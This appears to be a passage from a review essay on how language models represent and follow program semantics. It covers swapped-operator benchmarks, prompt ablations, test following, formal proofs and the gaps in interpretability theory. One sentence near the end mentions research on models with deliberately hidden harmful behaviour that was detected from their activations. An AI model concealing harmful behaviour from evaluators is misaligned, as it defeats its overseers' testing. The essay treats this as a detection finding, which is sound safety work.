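| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 97 | 78 | 68 |

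Across all models and both formats, the median loss was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for new symbols. In PLSemanticsBench, swapped operators caused the larger loss. The larger loss from new symbols here seems to count against the idea that the operators' old meanings are the main problem, but the new symbols also replace keywords such as `break`, which the swap leaves unchanged.

Swapping the meanings of `*` and `/` hides only one of the five faults, division by zero, which then looks like a harmless multiplication such as `a = (3045 * 0);`. Programs with this fault make up a sixth of the benchmark, so a model that ignored the swap and missed all of them would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost 18 to 27 points, and Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell after the swap. These losses are smaller than those from new symbols, but they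 are consistent with a model that keeps using the old meanings.

The scoring also counts some near misses as failures. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly explained that one program took a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

### Whether a prior can be knowledge of semantics

Both groups conclude that language models rely on priors, meaning what they learned in training, instead of the semantics they are given. This fairly describes many of the models. But these models may still represent what programs do, because a prior about `+` may itself represent the standard semantics. A Python interpreter implements Python's rules exactly, and it would also fail if the operators were swapped.

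Jin and Rinard trained a robot model whose hidden states held information specific to the rules it had learned from. If a similar model could read new rules, its existing representation might well interfere with applying them.

People would probably make mistakes too. A programmer who has read `+` as addition for years would have to concentrate to read it as subtraction every time. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study in which variable names affected how well people understood a program, even though the names don't change what it does. Still, someone with the rules in front of them would be unlikely to get 97 per cent of short programs wrong, as DeepSeek-Qwen did. Giving programmers the same prompts would show how much of the difficulty is specific to language models.

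The wrong answers could also help to explain the failures, since accuracy alone doesn't separate two possible causes. If a model usually gives the result that the standard rules would produce, it has executed the program correctly but used those rules instead of the changed ones. If its answers match neither set of rules, the conflict between them has disrupted its execution.

The newest models in PLSemanticsBench and PrEx date from 2025, so their results don't establish what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro already showed almost no reliance on priors on short programs, so this reliance isn't inevitable in language models. It remains unclear whether newer models can follow altered rules through hundreds of lines of code.

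### Learning an unfamiliar language

In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented PyLang, a minimal language that appears in no model's training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on it and tested them on 352 problems. The models quickly learned PyLang's syntax but still did better in Python.

This is somewhat surprising because models in the experiments by Christensen and colleagues could often transfer a function from one language to another, but those languages were all familiar. A model may represent what a program should do without having learned how to express it in PyLang. The language's small size might also matter if programs need more code to do the same job.

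Real languages with little public code cause similar problems. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a syntactically valid program for any of 100 tasks. On 32 other tasks that depended less on FORM's idioms, the newer GLM-5.3 succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time.

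*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better than putting examples or documentation in the prompt, and that further pre-training worked better still. Pre-training can use whole code files and manuals, while fine-tuning requires descriptions paired with programs.

Running code may be a good substitute for training. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned to use the programming language Cangjie by exploring the documentation and testing its own programs. It significantly outperformed both fine-tuning and a method that retrieves relevant documentation. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent writes a program that generates code in the unfamiliar language. If that program is in Python, the agent can do much of its reasoning in Python,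 so its success is weak evidence that the model has learned the new language's semantics.

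## How changes to a specification change the program

Researchers can change the request, rather than a program or the rules of its language, and compare the programs a model writes. Suppose someone adds the test `assert largest([]) is None` to a request for `largest`. A model that follows the test should add a check for an empty list, but it doesn't need to change the loop.

### Removing one part of a prompt

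Benchmark prompts often state a task several times. A prompt for `largest` might contain the sentence "return the largest number in a list", the header `def largest(numbers):` and the example `largest([3, 7, 5]) == 7`. The function's name also describes the task. *CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) tries to separate the effects of these parts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

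The diagram starts with four parts of the prompt: the prose, the code in the header, the words in the function's name, and the examples. The prose affects the meaning of the natural language, the header and examples affect the meaning of the code, and the name affects both. These two meanings are unobserved variables, and they affect the program and whether it passes its tests. Each part of the prompt can also affect the outcome directly.

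A part's total effect is the accuracy with the full prompt minus the accuracy without that part. To remove the name, Gupta and colleagues replaced it with a standard one, `func`. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests:

| Percentage points lost | GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval+ | GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP+ | WizardCoder 15B, HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
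| Prose | 42.1 | 19.1 | 30.5 | 33.5 |
| Header code | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Function name | 18.9 | 42.9 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Examples | 5.5 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

On MBPP+, GPT-4 Turbo apparently needed the function's name more than the description. But without the name, its errors shifted by about 30 points from wrong answers to crashes. A program that defines `largest` fails any test that calls `func`, even if it finds the maximum correctly, so the model may often have understood the task and got the interface wrong. In 7.2 per cent of cases it still used the original name, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised the benchmark.

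To measure direct effects, they changed a part's form while trying to keep its meaning. For example, they added code under `if False:`, which never runs, and replaced each `==` in the examples with two inequalities, `>=` and `<=`. The inequalities lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to spurious patterns learned in training. This explanation assumes that the meaning stayed the same, which isn't always true, because Python can compare two dictionaries with `==` but not with `>=`.

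They also assume that no outside factor influences both the prompt and the outcome. Overlap between the parts is a bigger problem. If the name and the prose both say "largest", removing either one might have no effect, even though the model needs one of them. The total effect therefore measures only what the rest of the prompt can't replace. Because the outcome is only whether the program passes, the method can't identify which part of the code changed.

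### Changing what a test asks for

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prose and the test inputs fixed and changed only the expected outputs. One request was "Remove duplicates from a list," which leaves the order of the output open. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], one version of the test expected [3, 1, 2], which keeps the order of first appearance, and the other expected [1, 2, 3], which sorts the numbers.

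Qwen3.6-27B followed both tests. It wrote a loop that tracks which values have already appeared for the first version, and `sorted(set(data))` for the second. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote `list(set(data))` both times, which guarantees neither order.

The study used 20 pairs of rules like this, which the researchers labelled A and B, with six sets of inputs for each pair. In one pair, the task is to find the position of the largest number, and the rules differ on whether a tie goes to the first position or the last. In a loop like the one in `largest`, this is the difference between `n > best` and `n >= best`. Every prompt had three tests, and the two rules disagreed on all three inputs. A model "switched" if both of its programs followed their own rule on 30 new inputs:

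| Programs that followed the rule (%) | A, from tests | B, from tests | A, stated in words | B, stated in words | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65.3 | 31.7 | 68.9 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 73.9 | 21.1 | 84.4 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 32.5 | 100 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 92.5 | 66.9 | 100 | 100 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 95.6 | 70.3 | 100 | 100 | 65.8 |

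The two largest models could implement every rule when the prompt stated it in words, so they failed because they did not adopt the rule that the tests implied. When Qwen2.5-Coder was given tests for rule B, 65 per cent of its programs still followed rule A and so should fail every test in their prompts.

The expected outputs still had a large effect. With only the test inputs, Qwen3.8 followed rule B 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent when the prompt included the outputs. Results varied greatly between rules, with Qwen3.8 switching every time on nine of the 20 pairs and never on three others. The models had their reasoning modes turned off and could not run their code. An agent that ran the three tests would notice if its program failed them.

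Following tests also makes models less accurate when the tests are wrong. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, incorrect expected outputs lowered the accuracy of the two largest models by 25 to 32 points compared with correct ones.

Tests that catch more bugs don't necessarily give a model a better description of the program it should write. Liang and colleagues chose sets of three tests that caught either 92 or 62 per cent of a collection of faulty programs. Models given the stronger tests did about as well as those given the weaker ones, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 points. But nearly all the faulty programs were artificial, so the stronger tests might not be much better at catching the mistakes models make.

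### Plans and comments from another model

A model can also first turn a description into a written plan. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write the plan and another write the program from the task and the plan. The plans could describe data structures, edge cases and the order of steps, but contained no code. A plan for `largest` might be to store the first number, replace it whenever a larger one appears, and return the stored number at the end.

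In 27 of 44 pairings, a model did at least as well with another model's plan as with its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and coding are largely separable. But this comparison was easy to pass, because in 17 of 26 cases models solved fewer problems with their own plans than with no plan. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, fell from 65.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench without a plan to 56.6 per cent with its own.

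Plans from a strong model had a much clearer effect. Qwen3-4B solved 24.6 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems alone and 50.1 per cent with plans by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same plans, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 58.3 to 71.1 per cent, above GPT-5.6 Sol's own 66.9 per cent. A short text can therefore contain much of what a weaker model is missing. These results don't show that a model forms a similar plan internally when it writes code directly.

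Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, took the opening comments from a stronger model's solution and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. When the stronger model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's accuracy by an average of 17.2 points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. Shuffling the lines of the correct comments preserved about two thirds of the benefit, so the comments seem to work mostly as separate hints.

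In the best-controlled test, a language model changed one step or the algorithm's name in each set of correct comments but kept the length and tone the same. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6 per cent of the problems without comments, 70.8 per cent with the correct comments and 48.2 per cent with the altered ones. The benefit therefore depended on the comments describing a correct solution.

Telling models to write more or different comments seldom helped. Only one of the four weaker models improved significantly. It gained 4.4 points, about a quarter of what it gained from the stronger models' comments. Wang and colleagues similarly found that models gained little from their own plans.

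### Measuring what written reasoning adds

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, use information theory to explain when reasoning helps. If X is the description, C is the written reasoning and Y is the correct code, they measure the value of the reasoning by the conditional mutual information

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

This is the uncertainty about the code given only the description, minus the uncertainty that remains after also reading the reasoning. In the earlier example, with three equally likely choices for an empty list, H(Y | X) is about 1.58 bits. Reasoning that always revealed the user's choice would remove all of that uncertainty.

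But a model that has read only the description has to guess this choice. If it produces C from X alone, C can't add information about the user's intention, so I(Y; C | X) is zero. Reasoning can still help by giving the model more steps to work out a solution that the description already determines, but the formula doesn't measure that benefit. If Y instead means the code the model writes, the quantity can be positive, but it then measures how strongly the reasoning influences the code, whether or not the code is right.

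The quantity also can't be negative, so it can't represent harmful reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that reasoning by a small model lowered average accuracy from 71.9 to 69.2 per cent, while reasoning by GPT-5 mini in the same format raised it to 76.7 per cent. They say that poor reasoning may increase H(Y | X, C). A single misleading text can increase uncertainty, but H(Y | X, C) is an average over all texts and can't exceed H(Y | X).

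They never estimate the quantity itself, using pass rates and the number of tokens as stand-ins. Their explanations can also fit opposite results. They say reasoning helps more on difficult tasks because the initial uncertainty is high, yet structured reasoning helped more in languages such as Java, where they say declared types make the initial uncertainty low. The account therefore describes the results after the fact and doesn't predict them.

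The only firm bound they give is that L tokens of reasoning, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, can supply at most L log₂ V bits. This bound is too loose to be useful. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it allows about 1,660 bits, a thousand times more than the example needs.

### Writing the formal specification

Models can also write the specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models the description and a working program for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and asked them to write a logical condition that every correct solution meets. The condition had to be in the language of Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

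The grader, COINS, tests each condition on particular inputs and outputs. For `largest`, it might substitute [3, 7, 5] for the list and 7 for the result. A language model then has to prove that 7 is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The grader also tries wrong results, such as 3. If the model proves that the condition holds for one of these, the condition is too weak.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote valid Rocq for 78 per cent of the tasks. Its condition provably accepted the first correct example for 61 per cent of the tasks and every correct example for 28 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest final score, 1.2 per cent.

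These scores depend heavily on the model that writes the proofs, which was also Gemini. Each task has an average of 756 correct examples, and one failed proof is enough to reject a condition. When Yang and colleagues used conditions that experts had written and reviewed, Gemini proved all the examples for only 30.5 per cent of tasks. A score of 28 per cent is therefore close to the score for expert-written conditions. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but that a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

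Every condition that accepted all the correct examples also passed the check for wrong results. The conditions may all have been strict enough, but the check is also lenient, because a condition passes if the prover either determines that it excludes the wrong result or fails to prove that it doesn't.

### Passing tests without a proof

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, compared models' test results with their ability to prove programs correct in Lean, another proof checker. On 20 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of small functions, the newest models' success rates were at or near 100 per cent on the tests but below 10 per cent on the proofs.

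The tests checked programs the models had written, but the proofs were about reference programs that came with the benchmark, so a model could write every program correctly and still score zero on the proofs.

In a larger experiment, the models had to prove their own programs correct or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for all 189 Verina tasks, and 142 of them passed the tests. It had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct, then up to 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. The gap between the number that passed the tests and the number proved correct therefore mainly reflects the model's difficulty in writing proofs, and is weak evidence that the code was wrong.

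Newer results support this reading. *P³* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in the 20-task comparison, produced both a program and a proof for 68.8 per cent of Verina when working as an agent. Planning the program and proof together raised this to 74.6 per cent. *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that revise their proofs using Lean's error messages, and each proves at least 84.7 per cent. General-purpose models given 128 attempts prove only 10.6 to 19.6 per cent.

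Agents have proved every theorem in VeriContest, another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). Whole software projects are still harder. The best system in *Vero* (2026) wrote and fully verified 27 of 43 projects.

Proof graders also differ in what they accept. Lean can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or one that relies on an extra assumption. The grader in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) therefore rejects any proof that changes the theorem or adds an axiom. Stricter rules can lower even a strong model's score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 100 benchmark tasks under the ordinary rules, but only 89 when the grader rejected proofs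 that used disallowed axioms.

### When the specification is incomplete

A program proved to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification leaves something out. Amrollahi and colleagues examined a bug in a function from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The function was supposed to generate the rearrangements of a list in which no position keeps its original value. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it worked on sorted lists and passed the project's tests. Given [1, 0], however, it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved.

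Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately wrote a partial Lean specification to target this bug. It catches the bug by requiring every accepted rearrangement to change the value at every position. A function that rejects every rearrangement would be useless, but someone could still prove that it meets the specification.

Tests have the opposite problem when they require more than the description does. When Liang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8 only the ambiguous descriptions, 81.4 per cent of its programs followed rule A and 14.7 per cent followed rule B. The same programs would score about 81 per cent on a benchmark that tested for rule A and about 15 per cent on one that tested for rule B, although at least 96 per cent of them satisfied the description.

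## Why theory trails measurement

Most of what researchers know about how large models handle code comes from measurement. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that current methods for dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. SAEs are meant to find a model's features, but "feature" has no satisfactory formal definition. They add that theories of why networks generalise haven't yet given interpretability researchers anything they can easily use.

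Barez and colleagues write in their review that methods for explaining models' internal mechanisms "have lagged behind" the models' capabilities. They also find no widely accepted standard for evaluating such explanations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) had reported the same gap a year earlier.

Others think a theory is on its way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it "learning mechanics" because it would describe training much as physics describes motion. One of its successes is a way to choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. If engineers scale a network's other settings with its width in a certain way, the best learning rate hardly changes as the network gets wider, so they can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

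That is a real prediction, but it has nothing to do with loops or variables. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they call interpretability "largely a qualitative science". A formal definition of features is on their list of problems that they expect theory to solve within a decade. The optimists and Sharkey and colleagues thus largely agree about what is missing today. (One researcher, Eric Michaud, is an author of both papers.)

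### What a theory would have to predict

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a theory. It should start from first principles, make mathematical statements and testable predictions, and cover training, hidden states and final weights together. It should also be simple and useful and have clear limits.

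For code models, such a theory would start from the architecture, training data and training procedure. Before anyone trained a probe, it would predict which properties of a program the model represents, in what form and at which layer. For `largest`, it would predict whether the model stores the value of `best`, only its role, or neither, and whether a linear probe could extract any stored information. It would also predict which specifications the model will implement incorrectly.

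Nobody can yet use a theory of training to predict what a model will learn, even for small models. Wu, Geiger and Millière designed their variable-lookup task and generated all the training data, but still wrongly expected the model to simulate programs line by line. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found predicted the model's mistakes on long lists, but they had to find the circuit in the trained model first, so the prediction came from measurement rather than from a theory of training.

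### Cheap measurements

Models' performance on code is unusually easy to measure because a computer can run the code and check the result. In the task designed by Marinov and colleagues, for example, models judge whether a program is valid under a given set of rules, so every answer is either right or wrong. A researcher can change a language's rules and run the same programs again to get a new set of correct answers with little extra work. Researchers have no similarly easy way to work out why a model stores a variable's type in one layer and not another.

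Networks are easy to inspect because researchers can record every weight, hidden state and training update. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building a theory to complexity, much of which comes from the data. A theory of what a model learns from GitHub would need a mathematical description of the patterns in GitHub's code.

Proofs about what transformers can compute, such as the theorem about compilers, leave out training. Simon and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since networks can clearly express enough functions but nobody knows how training selects a good one.

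A popular answer is that training favours simple functions, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity. They could use the length of the shortest program for the function, the size of a circuit or the size of the weights. For the loop that Chen and colleagues used, for example, adding 2 to the starting value of `a` takes fewer steps than running the loop, but it is only reliable for four turns. The shortcut would be simpler if we counted steps, but the loop might be simpler if we counted what a network must store to handle any number of turns.

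Training loss also doesn't show how a model stores a task. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers to nearly equal losses, but only one stored the task where the researchers could edit it.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even with full access to a network, researchers can find several explanations that fit it. The logical operation XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In Python, it could be either of these:

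```
(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, both versions return false, but the bracketed expressions are both true in the first version and both false in the second. A researcher who wants to know how a network computes XOR has to find out which set of intermediate results it uses, if either.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

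One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the researcher treats both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if the researcher treats only 2 as "true".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate results. Each match had to pass a swapping test like the one Wu, Geiger and Millière used, in which the output had to change as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total, so passing such a test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

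When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Large language models use the same weights for so many tasks that they might allow fewer interpretations than these results suggest, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

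The count of 85 is probably too high, because a circuit qualified if it worked alone, even if the full network would have worked just as well without it. Gao and colleagues also required that removing a circuit should damage the model. A similar rule would shorten the list but might still leave more than one circuit, as choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

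*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Powerful probes have a similar problem, because they can do the computation themselves. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but this assumes that models store information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

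Rival explanations also arise in practice. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements into one. The first, from 2023, proposed an algorithm. A 2024 study called that account incomplete and proposed another. A 2025 study found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them.

Having several explanations isn't a problem if they make identical predictions, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics do. But explanations of how a model handles code often make different predictions on new inputs. For example, "the model adds 2 to `a`" and "the model runs the loop" give the same result when the loop runs four times, but can give different results when it runs five times. A theory could help researchers choose between such explanations by predicting results for programs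 that nobody has tried.

### Comparing models without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set themselves an easier problem. They ask whether two models work in the same way, without first having to say what that way is. Their theory needs three definitions:

- A circuit is a network of variables, each computed from the input or from earlier variables, that ends in the model's output on a given task.
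- An interpretation is a simpler network of variables. A map from the circuit's variables to the simpler ones must preserve cause and effect, and the two outputs may differ only by a small fixed amount.
- An implementation of an interpretation is any set of functions for the circuit (in practice, any set of weights) that the interpretation fits.

Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For the sets {0, 1} and {0, 4} on a number line, the Hausdorff distance is 3, because the nearest member of the first set to 4 is 1.

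Nobody can list all the implementations, so the main theorems use hidden states instead. Let r be the error that remains when linear maps predict each model's hidden states from the other's. Then

d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + s + 2ω

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. The term s combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error in linearly relating each model's hidden states to its output. The term ω covers details of the circuit that the hidden states don't reveal. In the other direction, if d is less than ε, then

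ε ≥ (r − s) / (L + 1)

where L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the hidden states.

If r is 5 and s and L are both 1, ε must be at least 2, so the interpretations can't be very close. Similar hidden states are less conclusive. If r, s and ω are all 0 but κ₁ and κ₂ are both 3, the theorem guarantees only that d is at most 6. A broad interpretation such as "finds the maximum" has many different implementations and therefore a large κ, so the upper bound guarantees very little for it, even though Sun and Toneva describe similar representations as necessary and sufficient for equivalence.

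They also turn the idea into a practical test, which creates altered versions of each model by changing parts outside the relevant circuit. The test then checks whether a version's hidden states are closer to those of a sibling (another version of the same model) or to those of a version of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, the score is 0. A third theorem gives a lower bound on how often the sibling will be closer. The bound is weak if siblings differ greatly from each other, or if a version of the other model happens to have similar hidden states.

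To try the test on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand, each using a different algorithm to determine whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 3, [3, 1, 2] is one, but [1, 2, 2] isn't. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare the result with the sequence from 1 to n, while the other two use counting to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 versions of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate with n = 10. Versions of the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

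One test measures how similarly two models carry out the same task. When the task was completing English sentences with the right name, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies. If the test also works for code, researchers could study how a small model looks up a variable and then check whether a large one does it the same way. They would still have to work out the small model's algorithm themselves.

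### Explanations based on a substitute

Many explanations describe a substitute and not the model itself. SAEs approximate hidden states, and transcoders approximate the output of MLPs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine how far such a substitute can differ from the original. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of hidden states if

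‖h − SAE(h)‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ δ for every h in H

This means no number in the reconstructed vector is off by more than δ. For a transcoder, the definition compares its output with the MLP's.

Their verification method takes a box of hidden states, in which each number can vary within a fixed range, and computes limits on the error over the whole box. They prove that the method is sound, meaning that if it confirms a value of δ, the error does not exceed δ for any hidden state in the box. Like Cousot's abstract interpretation, the method may include results that can never occur, so it can fail to confirm a correct δ.

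The same calculation shows which features must stay among the K most active ones. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than K others can reach its lowest possible value. Suppose K is 2 and three features have these ranges:

| Feature | Value for the original text | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| B | 4.5 | 3 to 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 to 4 |

A and B are the top two for the original text. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A is certain to stay. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out. If m features are certain to stay, the overlap between the old and new sets (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set) is at least

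m / (2K − m)

which is 1/3 here.

Ladner and Althoff found that swapping a single word for a synonym could reduce the overlap among the top 20 features to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder (SAE), and to 0.70 in the worst layer of its transcoder. They then retrained a GPT-2 SAE to be more robust. This cut the confirmed δ by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the SAE's top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20, an overlap of at most 0.08.

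The substitute is only partly responsible for the changes in features. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21 per cent of the single-word swaps, so some features should have changed. The boxes also contain vectors that no real sentence would produce, which makes the guarantees pessimistic. The results show that a feature's label may describe the substitute's response to a particular wording rather than a stable part of the model's computation, but they don't directly show that a network has several valid explanations.

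Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to borrow a solution from physics called renormalisation, a family of methods for describing a system at a coarser scale while keeping track of which details matter. SAEs also have a scale. A small one might have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want methods that can guarantee when it is safe to ignore the finer details, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet provide such methods.

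### What to compare a request with

Simon and colleagues say one reason interpretability has remained qualitative is that functions that mean something to people are hard to write down mathematically. As an example, they suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using an image's pixel values.

Programs largely avoid this difficulty because a formal semantics defines exactly what they do. For the function `largest`, researchers can compare a model's hidden states with the true value of its variable `best` at every step. The request "return the largest number in a list" has no such definition, and there are at least two ways to supply one. Its meaning could be the set of all programs that satisfy it, or a probability distribution over what people who write it want.

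Until researchers agree on how to define a request's meaning, no theory can specify what a perfect representation of it would contain. Suppose a model always writes a function that stops with an error on an empty list, and its hidden states contain no trace of other ways to handle that case. The model has lost part of the meaning if the meaning is the set of acceptable programs, but if it is a distribution over programs, the loss depends on how many people want something else. Christensen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using functions with exact definitions, such as the sum of a number's digits.

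### Whether engineers need a theory

Barez and colleagues suggest that nobody may need to understand a model's mechanisms if its safety can be guaranteed another way. This argument is especially strong for code, because a proof that `largest` meets its specification holds for every input, however the model wrote the function. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped inspire it. But that history also supports the view that theory isn't needed, since engineers built working engines without it.

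In reply, Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside models will remain essential in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. They cite models with deliberately hidden harmful behaviour, which standard evaluations missed but researchers detected from the models' activations. This is a good reason to measure what happens inside models, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a theory.

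A stronger reply is that a proof can't show whether the model misread the request. If the same model writes the tests, they may contain the same misreading, and the program will pass. With a theory that predicted which requests a model is likely to misread, engineers would know when to ask the user a question.

Engineers could learn some of this by trying thousands of requests and recording the mistakes. For a small function with a complete formal specification, they don't need a theory. A theory would help most where they have no measurements, such as for a model they haven't trained yet or a kind of request that no benchmark includes.
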